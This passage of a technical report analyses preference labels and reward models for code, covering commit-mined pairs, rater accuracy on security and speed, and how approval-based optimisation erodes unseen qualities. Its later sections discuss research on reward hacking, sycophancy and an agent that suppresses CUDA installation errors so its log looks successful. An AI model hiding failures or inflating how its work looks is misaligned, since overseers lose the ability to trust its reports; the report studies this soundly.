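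The yes-or-no question also means that the critic can remove a commit that made the code worse but can't label the old version as better. Every surviving pair therefore labels the new version as better.

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) puts further conditions on the commits. It trains code reward models on more than 350,000 pairs, many of them mined from GitHub. Each mined commit must change a single file, belong to a merged pull request and not have been reverted later. The project must have at least 15 stars, five contributors and ten reported issues. Several language models then have to agree that the change has one clear purpose, and each pair gets a label for correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, or security. The paper describes the merge as implicit human validation. Merging is a reasonable filter, but METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the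 human patches that their own projects had merged.

*CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) uses GitHub history to score code reviews instead of code. Its reward model learns from whether developers resolved a review comment or changed the lines the comment referred to. A comment therefore gets credit for producing a change, even if the developer made it only to get the pull request merged.

Model developers can also ask for revisions directly. When Meta collected preferences on responses about images for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators could edit the response they had chosen. Labelling the edited response as better assumes, as with a commit, that the revision improved on the original. The assumption is better justified here because the editor has just compared two responses and is trying to improve one of them. But the label still depends on what the editor notices, and an annotator who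 misses a security weakness when choosing a response will probably miss it when editing too.

### Applying the rule to Stack Overflow edits

Mondal and Roy didn't train a model, but their counts show what would happen if a developer labelled the latest version of every edited answer as better. The calculation uses only pairs in which a given measurement changed, and takes that measurement as the truth:

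$$\text{share labelled wrongly} = \frac{\text{pairs that got worse}}{\text{pairs that got worse} + \text{pairs that got better}}$$

When revised, 441 snippets that already had security weaknesses gained more, 401 snippets with none gained at least one, and 162 lost some or all of their weaknesses. The rule of preferring the revised version would be wrong about security on $441 + 401 = 842$ of these 1,004 pairs, or 84%.

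| Measure | Later version better | Later version worse | Share labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses | 162 | 842 | 84% |
| Bugs | 990 | 2,481 | 71% |
| Code smells | 1,227 | 2,762 | 69% |
| Code readability | 30.0% of edits | 49.7% of edits | 62% |
| Running time | 3,797 | 3,372 | 47% |
| Relevance to the question | 50,616 | 36,175 | 42% |
| Function calls | 3,648 | 2,621 | 42% |
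| Code runs | 4,437 | 2,937 | 40% |

The last column and some of the totals for worse versions are this report's own calculations. Choosing at random would give 50% in every row. If Bandit's warnings are the standard, a developer would do much better on security by always preferring the *earlier* version.

They are a poor standard, though, because longer code inflates the error rates for security and bugs. The 84% is therefore how often the label would disagree with a count of warnings, and the share of edits that actually made code less safe could be much lower. The running-time row mostly reflects timing noise.

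Most pairs don't appear in the security row because 96.7% of the parsable snippets had the same number of security warnings before and after the edit. The rule still labels one version of each pair as better. Those labels give no information about security, but they train the reward model to give higher scores to whatever else the editor changed, such as an added example or tidier spacing. A label can also be right about one dimension and wrong about another, as when an edit fixes a crash but makes the code less safe.

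Commits from well-run projects may be much more reliable than Stack Overflow edits, since tests and maintainers have had a chance to stop the bad ones. Liu and colleagues don't report the same count for their commits. Running a static analyser and the project's tests on the code before and after a sample of these commits would show how often the rule fails for them.

### Random errors and errors that lean one way

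The damage from wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random. The Bradley–Terry formula, which *CodeScaler* (2026) and many other code reward models use, shows the difference. If people prefer one response to another with probability $p$, the formula matches that probability only when the first response's score exceeds the second's by the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Suppose careful raters would choose the safer of two functions 90 times in 100. The gap should be $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$. Now suppose that some accident flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the code looks like. The safer function then wins with probability

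$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

If the accident flips one label in five, $q = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, and the learned gap is $\ln(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$. This is about half as large as it should be, but the reward model still scores the safer function higher. The right response keeps the higher score as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

More data makes the direction of the preference clearer. With one label in five flipped, the developer needs about 2.8 times as many pairs as with correct labels to be equally sure that the result isn't due to chance ($1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2 = 1/0.36$). More pairs won't bring the gap back to 2.20, but a developer who knows the error rate can recover the original probability from $p = (q - \varepsilon)/(1 - 2\varepsilon)$.

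Random errors can still skew a reward model when they are more common in labels about some dimensions of quality than others. If labels about speed are accurate and one in five labels about security is random, the reward model will give security too little weight compared with speed.

Errors that are mostly in one direction are a bigger problem. If a reward model's only input were which version of a Stack Overflow answer has more security warnings, training it on the 1,004 pairs above would teach it to score that version $\ln(842/162) \approx 1.65$ higher, because that version is labelled "better" in 842 of them (84%). With 100 times as many pairs from the same source, the gap would be nearly the same. The margin of error on the 84% would shrink from about 2.3 percentage points to 0.2, so the developer would be more certain of the wrong answer (own calculations).

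A real reward model reads the whole snippet, so it might learn to prefer longer code rather than weaknesses themselves. That would be less perverse but still harmful, because longer code contains more weaknesses on average.

Asking several people about each pair also helps only with random errors. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset with a section on code, has three to five people judge each pair of responses and keeps the three judgements that agree best. If three people each make independent mistakes 20% of the time, a majority of them is wrong only about 10% of the time (own calculation). If none of them knows that a certain function is unsafe, they will agree on the wrong label, and filtering for agreement will keep it.

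The Anthropic researchers tested a related problem with made-up data. They ranked 676 symbols in an arbitrary order, pretrained reward models on scrambled versions of that order, and then trained them on the original. The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more slowly the models learned the original one. With enough scrambling, they did worse than a model with no pretraining. Symbols are much simpler than code, but the experiment shows that pretraining on many easily collected comparisons can be worse than no pretraining if their ranking differs enough from the one the developer wants.

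### How much careful labelling can fix

A careful developer wouldn't use every Stack Overflow edit as it stands, so the 84% is close to a worst case. The developer can remove changes with no clear benefit, use the commit message to find out what each remaining change was for, and label it only on that dimension. If the message describes a fix for an SQL injection, the developer can label the new version safer without also labeling it faster. The comments that Tang and Nadi matched to later Stack Overflow edits could serve the same purpose, since many of them describe what was wrong with the code.

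Liu and colleagues' results give this defence some support. They trained small models on the filtered commits alone and tested them on pairs labelled by running the code or using security analysers. The models chose the more secure version in 82% to 97% of pairs, the opposite of what the raw Stack Overflow counts suggest. On correctness, they scored only 48% to 56%, about the same as guessing.

The filter explains only part of the security result. Liu and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on unfiltered commits, so we can't tell how many bad labels the critic removed. The critic also wrote the criteria and rewrote the code, so the smaller models may have learned more about security from Llama 3 than from the developers who made the commits. Without extra training, the critic chose the secure version in 96.6% of the test pairs but the correct program in only 55.7%, so filtering with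 it won't remove many commits that break correct code.

Strict filtering can also remove too many difficult examples. For some of Llama 3's coding examples, Meta had earlier versions of the model score each response for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks. Benchmark performance fell at first, mainly because the filter had removed too many of the difficult problems. Meta restored performance by revising responses to the hardest problems until they passed. A filter on commits could also remove difficult examples, because a critic is more likely to see a clear improvement in a simple renaming than in a subtle change to how two threads share data.

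There is better evidence for labelling each dimension separately. When Paul and colleagues trained a model only on correctness pairs, it scored 90% on correctness but 59% on speed and 62% on readability and maintainability. Training the same model on all five kinds of pair raised the last two scores to 84% and 86%. Most of that gain came from the extra pairs, since telling the model which criterion to apply added only about two points to its average score, from 87.9% to 89.8%. Naming the criterion made more difference in one of Liu and colleagues' tests, where removing it from the prompt lowered a model's security score from 95.2% to 82.6%. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, build a separate preference task for each of six properties, including security, efficiency and conciseness.

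The high scores in *Themis* don't show whether the labels are right, because many of the test pairs come from the same kind of commit mining as the training pairs. Commit-mined pairs make up 91% of the test pairs for readability and maintainability, and 78% of those for security (own calculations). On these pairs, a model is marked correct when it prefers the later version. If later versions tend to be longer or more heavily commented for reasons unrelated to quality, a model can score well by preferring longer or more heavily commented code.

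Speed is a fairer test, since only 18% of the pairs come from commits (own calculation) and most of the others are based on measured performance. The model's score of 84% on speed is good evidence that it can recognise faster code. But its training data also included measured speed comparisons from programming contests, so the result doesn't show that it learned this from commits.

Some developers create preference labels that don't depend on anyone's approval by deliberately making one version of the code worse. *RightDiff* (2026) trains partly on pairs made by inserting bugs into programs, with error comments and similar clues removed so that the model can't pick the right version from its style. But the method covers only the kinds of bug that somebody thought to insert, and the training mix also includes human preferences from HelpSteer3.

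## Which quality dimensions raters can judge

Liu and colleagues built CodePrefBench, a benchmark of 1,364 pairs of code snippets, and had 18 developers judge the pairs, including on which snippet was more secure. Three developers labelled each pair, and the majority decided. People who vote on Stack Overflow answers rarely make this kind of side-by-side comparison.

For 1,219 of the pairs, a program determined the right answer. The 660 correctness pairs each contained a human-written solution and a model's solution that had failed its tests. The 352 speed pairs each contained two correct solutions that needed different numbers of processor instructions. The 207 security pairs each contained a snippet that a static analyser had flagged and GPT-4o's repair of it, which the analyser no longer flagged.

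About 95% of the developers had more than two years of programming experience, and 43% rated their Python skills as advanced. Each took 7.8 minutes per pair on average, so a pair took 23.4 person-minutes, which would cost about $6.10 at California's minimum wage.

### Missing a difference and getting it backwards

| | Correctness | Speed | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |
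| Raters chose the better snippet | 75.5% | 69.6% | 22.7% |
| No preference | 18.8% | 10.6% | 73.9% |
| Raters chose the worse snippet | 5.7% | 19.8% | 3.4% |
| Right when they made a choice | 93% | 78% | 87% |
| "Very high" confidence | 31.8% | 11.3% | 19.2% |
| "Low" confidence | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The published accuracy counts a tie as half right. The figures in the four rows below it, except the 73.9%, were calculated for this report from the accuracy and the share of ties.

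The raters scored 59.7% on security, close to the 50% expected from guessing, mostly because they failed to see a difference between the snippets. They called 153 of the 207 pairs equally secure, and calling every pair equal would also have scored 50%. In the 54 pairs where they did choose, they picked the secure snippet 47 times (own calculations).

Raters judged speed more often than security, but less accurately. They had an opinion on nine pairs in ten, and they picked the slower program in one pair in five. If a developer threw away the ties and trained on the rest, 22% of the speed labels would be wrong, compared with 13% of the very few security labels.

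Most preference data, though, records only which snippet raters think is better overall. It doesn't show when they saw no difference in security, and the label may well favour the unsafe snippet.

Asking raters how confident they are wouldn't reveal this. Nobody reported low confidence on any dimension, and "very high" confidence was more common for security than for speed. The developers wrote in their notes that they could test correctness by hand, but that speed and security were hard to judge without specialist knowledge. They also spent longer on speed and security, about 9 minutes per pair compared with 6.8 for correctness.

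The raters may have been better at judging security than these results suggest. The analyser's verdicts were treated as correct, but some of the code it flagged may have been harmless, in which case a rater who called the pair equal was right. Raters could also choose a tie, and they might have done better if they had been required to pick a snippet. Google's small Gemma 2 9B model expressed no preference on about 95% of the security pairs (own calculation), but after Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on their synthetic pairs, it chose the secure snippet in 92% to 97% of them. The training may have taught it something new, but it may also have made it less likely to choose a tie.

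The 84.9% on correctness, by contrast, probably overstates how well raters can judge it, because the tasks were short, self-contained functions, which are about the easiest code to check by hand. On the harder competition problems that Wen and colleagues used, people's judgements tracked correctness only loosely.

### How well models judge the same dimensions

Liu and colleagues also tested the leading language models of 2024. The best model chose the correct program in 68.9% of pairs, well below the human raters, but the best scores were 81.2% on speed and 99.5% on security. These results don't show how the models of late 2026 compare with people.

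Paul and colleagues tested more than 50 reward models on a newer and harder set of about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages. The models showed limited ability to judge qualities other than correctness, roughly the opposite of the 2024 pattern. One likely reason is that the older security pairs were too easy, since most models had nearly perfect scores on them. A repair by GPT-4o may also have a recognisable style, which would let a model pick it without understanding the weakness.

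Some older experiments are still useful because they changed one thing at a time. Liu and colleagues trained preference models on code without comments, told the models which dimension to judge, and then varied both conditions.

| Average accuracy on the three dimensions | Mistral Nemo (12B) | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No comments, specific criterion | 75.7% | 73.5% |
| General criterion | 74.6% | 71.8% |
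| No criterion | 70.6% | 63.2% |
| Comments added only at testing | 74.8% | 70.4% |
| Comments in both training and testing | 70.4% | 69.1% |

Removing the criterion lowered scores most on security, where the smaller model fell from 91.8% to 73.9%. Its score on speed fell from 69.3% to 60.8%. The larger model's score on correctness rose slightly, from 63.0% to 64.8%. A model with no instructions may already judge mainly whether code works, so telling it to judge correctness adds little.

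Adding comments at test time lowered accuracy on correctness from 63.0% to 59.1% in the larger model and from 59.5% to 53.3% in the smaller one, even though comments don't change what a program does. Scores on speed and security barely changed. Liu and colleagues suspect that reassuring comments make faulty code look good, particularly to a model that writes such comments itself. Training with comments didn't teach the models to ignore them, as the last row shows.

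Both experiments tested models, so we can only infer that people respond the same way. This is worth checking because a rater asked only which answer is better is in much the same position as a model given no criterion.

### What running the code adds

A programmer can often work out what a short function does by reading it carefully, but that's much harder for a web page or a game. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website that runs the code for its users. A user types a request, two anonymous models respond, and the site shows the results of both programs side by side. The user can click through them, edit the code and then vote. In one example, two models wrote code for a picture gallery. Both programs looked reasonable as source code, but only one produced an attractive, working grid.

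The site collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months. Zhuo and colleagues analysed 4,731 votes, all from conversations with at least two requests in which the code had run. They therefore had no comparison group of people who only read the code. They cite older studies in which people often misjudged correctness without running programs, but they can't tell from these votes how much running the code improves human judgement.

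People who run the code tend to agree. Two programmers with more than five years' experience repeated 470 of the comparisons, running every snippet and taking up to ten minutes each. One agreed with the original vote in 80.4% of cases and the other in 86.0%, and they agreed with each other in 83.2%. Most of the disagreements were over details, such as how two working programs handled input or displayed errors. High agreement doesn't rule out the possibility that the raters all missed the same problems.

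The researchers tested 15 language models as reward models, with and without execution of the programs. Each model had to predict which of two programs the user had preferred, or whether the user had called a tie. With logs and screenshots from the running programs, 13 of the 15 did better, by an average of 5.3 percentage points (own calculation). GPT-4o improved from 54.6% to 63.8%, and the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from 58.7% to 66.2%. Two versions of InternVL3 got worse, one of them falling from 57.3% to 46.8%, so the extra material evidently made prediction harder for some models.

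Among the 13 that improved, the average gain was 13.7 points on diagrams, 6.8 on problem solving and 3.4 on web design (own calculations). Although appearance matters a lot in web design, the gain there was probably small because the models saw only initial screenshots. These can show a whole diagram, but users have to click through a web page to find out whether its buttons work.

"Accuracy" in this test means agreement with votes. A model given the same picture the voter saw should predict the vote better, whether or not the voter chose the better code. The gains are therefore good evidence that visible results influence people's choices, but weaker evidence that the choices were right.

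People also don't test for long. Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which users tried out a program's interface, 72.0% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Half a minute is enough to notice a blank page or a button that doesn't work, but rarely enough to find the one date format that breaks a form, let alone a security weakness. The site also waits for both programs to finish running before it shows either result. This keeps slow connections and slow models from influencing the vote, but it hides some differences in how fast the programs run.

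### Experts disagree about comments and structure

Raters would still disagree about some code even with more time and better tools. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected about 2,900 pairs of Python solutions that both work but differ in how heavily they are commented, how far they are split into functions, how readable they are, or how their running time and memory use grow with input size. This last property, *algorithmic complexity*, is unrelated to cyclomatic complexity.

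Seventy-three experts rated the pairs, three to a pair. The six-point scale ran from a strong preference for one snippet to a strong preference for the other, with no neutral option. The researchers told the experts how the snippets differed, so nobody could overlook the difference.

| What differs between the snippets | Average gap between two experts' ratings |
|---|---|
| Amount of commenting | 1.93 points |
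| Division into functions | 1.81 points |
| Algorithmic complexity | 1.67 points |
| Readability | 1.49 points |

Two people who picked points on this scale at random would differ by 1.94 points on average (own calculation), so the experts agreed on commenting hardly more than they would have by chance. The comparison is rough because it assumes that every point on the scale is equally popular. In one pair, both snippets generated Fibonacci numbers, but one had a comment on almost every step. One expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version, while the other two clearly preferred the one with few comments.

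In a separate survey, 25 software engineers said that the importance of all four properties depends on the company's or project's requirements. A label that records only which snippet a rater preferred leaves out those requirements, and a reward model trained on such labels learns what most of the raters preferred.

Algorithmic complexity is harder to treat as a matter of taste, because on a large enough input one program will be faster, and a profiler can show which. Mokhova and colleagues examined 20 pairs on which GPT-5 mini disagreed with at least one expert, and found that some disagreements came from unstated assumptions. The model sometimes favoured the program that was faster on average, where an expert might care more about the worst case. Either choice can be sensible depending on what the program is for, so someone has to specify its purpose.

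GPT-5 mini came closest of five models to matching the overall spread of the experts' ratings, but its rating of an individual pair was typically 1.85 points away from the experts' average. A model can evidently learn how often people like comments and still fail to predict which ones they like.

CodePrefBench has a similar result. For 309 programming tasks, Liu and colleagues asked three developers which of two responses they would use, without specifying a quality dimension. Only 145 pairs (47%, own calculation) yielded a preference without conflicts. The benchmark leaves out the rest, which is reasonable for a test with an answer key but makes human preference look more settled than it is.

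### Useful code that fails its tests

Raters can also prefer code they know is broken. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) showed 49 professional programmers short Python tasks, each with a correct solution and a model's attempt. The programmers judged whether the two were equivalent, how useful the attempt would be as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to fix.

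Raters gave an average rating of at least "somewhat useful" to 75 of the 77 attempts that passed their tests and to 90 (42%) of the 213 that failed. One of those 90 failed attempts was meant to count a number's even and odd digits. It failed on negative numbers, but a single call to Python's `abs()` function, which drops the minus sign, would have fixed it.

Raters' scores for the value of an attempt correlated at 0.94 with their scores for how little effort it would take to fix, and at 0.87 with their scores for its accuracy. The same person gave all three scores within minutes, which probably raised both correlations. The 42% isn't a typical rate, because the researchers deliberately included more tasks on which test results conflicted with similarity to the correct solution.

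These programmers had the tests and a correct solution in front of them, and their ratings were reasonable because code that needs one small repair does save time. But the ratings assume that somebody will make the repair, and a developer who uses them as a reward loses that condition. The assumption was fair in 2022, when assistants mostly suggested a few lines at a time to a person who was already editing, but it's a poor one for a coding agent whose owner merges its work within minutes.

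### Misplaced confidence about security

People who write code with an assistant also judge its suggestions when they decide which to keep. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave programmers security-related tasks in several languages. Participants with access to an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex wrote less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities.

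Later experiments haven't consistently found that assistants make code less secure. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) review several in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. In one, 58 students wrote a shopping list program in C, and those with an assistant produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. In another, 25 students and professionals wrote more secure solutions to the harder of two problems when they had GitHub Copilot, with no difference on the easier one.

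Jost and colleagues then ran a larger experiment of their own, asking 159 developers, most of them freelancers, to build the login and link-management functions of a small website in Python. A third worked without AI, a third had the free version of Google's Gemini and a third the paid version. Everyone had instructions to pay attention to security. Two researchers checked the 138 working submissions for five kinds of weakness.

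| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average security score, out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Developers' own security rating, out of 7 | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
| Insecure password storage | 40.4% | 17.1% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor input checks | 83% | 90% | 78% |

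Cross-site scripting lets an attacker's text run as code in another user's browser. Cross-site request forgery lets a malicious site send requests to another site as a user who is logged in there.

The differences in security score between the groups weren't statistically significant, though they favoured Gemini and the study could have missed a modest benefit. The result can be reconciled with that of Perry and colleagues, who tested a much older model on different tasks, but it makes "assistants lead people to write insecure code" a poor general rule. The group without AI also had help. Across the whole study, 84 participants consulted Stack Overflow, and Jost and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which developers who relied on that site wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books.

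All three groups were overconfident. The developers rated the security of their code above 5 out of 7 on average, but the code avoided about two of the five weaknesses. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a favourable rating is hard to justify for a website that is open to three common attacks. Gemini can't be the main cause of the overconfidence, since the group without AI was nearly as confident as the others.

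The pattern of weaknesses suggests that people check for the attacks they have heard of. Nineteen participants said they had guarded against SQL injection, and those vulnerabilities were relatively rare in the finished code. Only four mentioned cross-site request forgery, and nearly every submission was open to it. Self-reported security experience didn't noticeably help. Participants who had it scored 1.95 on average, and those who didn't scored 2.20.

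An assistant won't necessarily fill these gaps. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an interview and observation study of 15 professional engineers, reports that assistants produce plausible code with incomplete security unless someone explicitly asks for more. One of Jost and colleagues' participants said Gemini's first answers stored passwords as plain text. A user who doesn't notice the problem will keep such an answer, and a developer who trains on what users keep will count it as a success.

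### What reveals each dimension

The table sorts quality dimensions by the lowest-effort method likely to reveal a problem. "Experiment" means somebody tested people or models on the point, while "inference" means the conclusion goes beyond those tests. None of the experiments above tested whether people can judge memory use.

| What reveals it | Quality dimension | Grounds | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
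| Reading | Wordiness and breaches of project style | METR's maintainers objected to these in patches that had passed their tests | Experiment |
| Reading | Commenting and division into functions | The differences are plain to see, but Mokhova and colleagues found that experts disagree about which version is better | Experiment on disagreement; inference on visibility |
| Running | Correctness of short functions | Raters scored 84.9% in the study by Liu and colleagues, and said they could test by hand | Experiment on accuracy; inference that running made the difference |
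| Running | Appearance and basic behaviour of interactive programs | Execution results helped most of the models tested by Zhuo and colleagues to predict votes | Experiment for models; inference for people |
| Specialised tool: large test suite | Correctness on unusual inputs | Wen and colleagues' subjects wrote only a few simple tests per program | Inference |
| Specialised tool: profiler | Speed | Raters picked the slower program in about a fifth of Liu and colleagues' pairs | Experiment on raters; inference on the remedy |
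| Specialised tool: static analyser | Security weaknesses with a known pattern | Raters saw no difference in 73.9% of pairs that an analyser told apart | Experiment, with the analyser as answer key |
| Specialised tool: security audit | Security weaknesses that depend on the rest of the program | Paul and colleagues note that static analysers mostly match surface patterns | Inference |
| Time in use | Ease of later changes | Corrective changes to merged code appear only over months, as in Xia and Miller's data | Inference from observation |
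| Time in use | Speed and reliability under real load | Short trials don't reproduce real traffic or data | Inference |

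## Why training on approval can worsen what raters miss

Training on raters' choices can make code less secure even when raters can't see differences in security and so have no reason to choose the less secure program. This can happen if the things raters like tend to come with weaker security, or if the policy learns to write code that looks better than it is. Without either effect, we might expect raters' mistakes in both directions to cancel out and leave security unchanged.

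### Choosing the most approved of 16 programs

The simplest way to optimise for approval is *best-of-n sampling*, which needs no training. A model writes n programs for the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

Suppose approval and security are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and a straight line describes how one varies with the other) with correlation $r$. If we measure each in standard deviations from its average, programs with approval $a$ have average security $r a$. The most approved of 16 programs is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in approval, so its security shifts by

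$$1.77 \times r$$

| Correlation between approval and security | Best of 2 | Best of 16 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.34 | +1.06 | +1.94 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| -0.2 | -0.11 | -0.35 | -0.65 |

The correlations are illustrative, and the shifts are this report's own calculations. At a correlation of 0, raters' choices are unrelated to security, so selecting the programs they prefer leaves average security unchanged. At -0.2, the program raters like most out of 16 has an average security level below that of about 64% of the programs the model writes. A correlation this weak would be hard to notice in a few dozen comparisons.

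*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general version that doesn't assume bell curves. Let $g$ be any property of a response, such as whether it contains a vulnerability, and let $U$ be the share of the model's responses that score no higher than this one. Best-of-n sampling changes the average of $g$ by $n\,\text{Cov}(g, U^{n-1})$, where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. For RLHF with a strong drift penalty $\beta$, the change is about $\text{Cov}(g, r_\phi)/\beta$, where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score. In both cases, a fault becomes more common if it is over-represented among high-scoring responses.

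They tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt containing a mistake, public reward models scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Best-of-n sampling then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The experiment didn't involve code, but it supports the idea that the same optimisation can help or harm, depending on whether the unwanted behaviour is associated with lower or higher reward.

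### When hidden qualities compete with visible ones

One reason for a negative association is that both kinds of quality draw on the same limited resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a world with $L$ attributes that a person values. The person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute of the state $s$. Only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, and $C$ also rises with every attribute, so when $C(s) = 0$, raising one attribute requires lowering another. An optimiser maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

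If the optimiser reaches a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum, because otherwise the optimiser could reduce that attribute further to increase something the proxy rewards. This needn't be harmful overall, since the rewarded attributes might be worth more than the omitted ones.

Their stronger theorem says that the person's utility eventually falls below any level we choose, whichever attributes the proxy includes. It has two main conditions:

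- For every utility level $u$, the set of possible states with $U(s) \ge u$ must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less relative to what it costs.
- At least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum.

For code, the shared resource could be the length of an answer or the effort a model puts into it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a content recommendation system in which utility is the sum of four attributes and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose a rater sees two of the attributes, such as clear presentation and correct results on ordinary inputs, but misses the other two, security and the handling of rare inputs. All four start at 3, and none can go below 0.

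| Stage | Each visible quality | Each hidden quality | Visible total | Overall total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Spare budget goes to visible qualities | 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| Whole budget goes to visible qualities | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

These numbers are illustrative (own calculation). Training on approval helps a lot at first because spare effort is available. The last step raises the visible total by 1.3 and lowers hidden quality by 6, but a rater sees only the gain. The program still ends up better than it started because the hidden qualities can't fall below 0. In reality, a missing comment does little damage, but a security hole that exposes a customer database can cost more than the program was worth.

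The theorem fits some parts of security better than others. Input checks add lines, and people often object to long code. But a safe database query is about as short as an unsafe one, so a model can write it without giving up anything a rater likes. Raters also notice some security problems, as they did in the comparisons by Liu and colleagues. Giving security a small weight in the objective is better than omitting it, so the theorem is a warning about a limiting case, not a prediction about any particular training run.

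### Rewarding what the rater believes happened

The optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model neglects what the proxy leaves out. A policy can also gain reward by changing what the rater sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a theory of raters who have only partial information.

Let $s$ be everything that happened while an agent worked and $G(s)$ its true value. The rater sees only an observation $o(s)$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(s' \mid o(s))$ about which sequence of events $s'$ produced it. The rater then judges the work by its expected value under that belief:

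$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average value the rater believes it has. Lang and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF, given unlimited comparisons, favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$.

In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can make the command discard error messages by adding a short instruction to it. If the installation then fails, the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had stopped after the drivers. Hiding a failure reduces the user's payoff by a further $r$ points. A rater who sees such a log thinks there is a probability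 $p_H$ that the agent hid a failure.

The rater scores an open failure at $1 - 5 = -4$ and the ambiguous log at $1 - p_H(5 + r)$. Hiding therefore looks better than an open failure whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, $r$ is 5, and the rater suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.2. The paper's formulas then give the following averages (own calculation).

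| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | Value the rater believes |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 1 | 5 |
| Stops | 1 | -1 |

RLHF rewards hiding the errors more than showing them, although hiding them is worth 2.5 points less. The agent can learn to do this without intending to deceive, because it only has to try both commands during training and earn more reward for the one that hides the errors.

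Training on approval can also lead an agent to produce output the user doesn't want. Suppose an agent has to install the Python library NumPy, which normally produces a message only if the installation fails. If the rater is too trusting and assumes that a silent log means success, the agent can earn more reward by skipping the installation. A rater who is too sceptical will instead reward the agent for proving it did the work with a long log that the user would rather not have.

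The general theorem covers both mistakes. Let $\bar{E}^{+}(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the policy's work, counting underestimates as zero, and let $\bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$ be the average underestimate, defined in the same way. Suppose $\pi^*$ is truly optimal but doesn't maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but isn't truly optimal. If each sequence of events always produces the same observation, at least one of these must hold:

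$$\bar{E}^{+}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) > \bar{E}^{+}(\pi^*) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \bar{E}^{-}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) < \bar{E}^{-}(\pi^*)$$

In the first case, the policy makes its work look better than it is, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. In the second, it gives up true value to avoid being underrated, which they call *overjustification*. At least one must occur because, for any policy, $J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$. The policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than $\pi^*$, so this difference is larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

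A model can do either in many ways when it writes code. A program that catches every error and continues silently will look sound in a short trial, and a model can add needless comments and status messages to reassure a reader. Lang and colleagues ran small simulations with an artificial rater, and the agent's behaviour changed almost exactly where their formulas predicted. This confirms the mathematics, but the simulations didn't measure how suspicious real raters are or test whether real raters weigh probabilities as consistently as the theory assumes.

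### How true reward rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting model. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised language models against those reward models, and tracked the gold model's scores.

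They measured distance as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed these curves, in which $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

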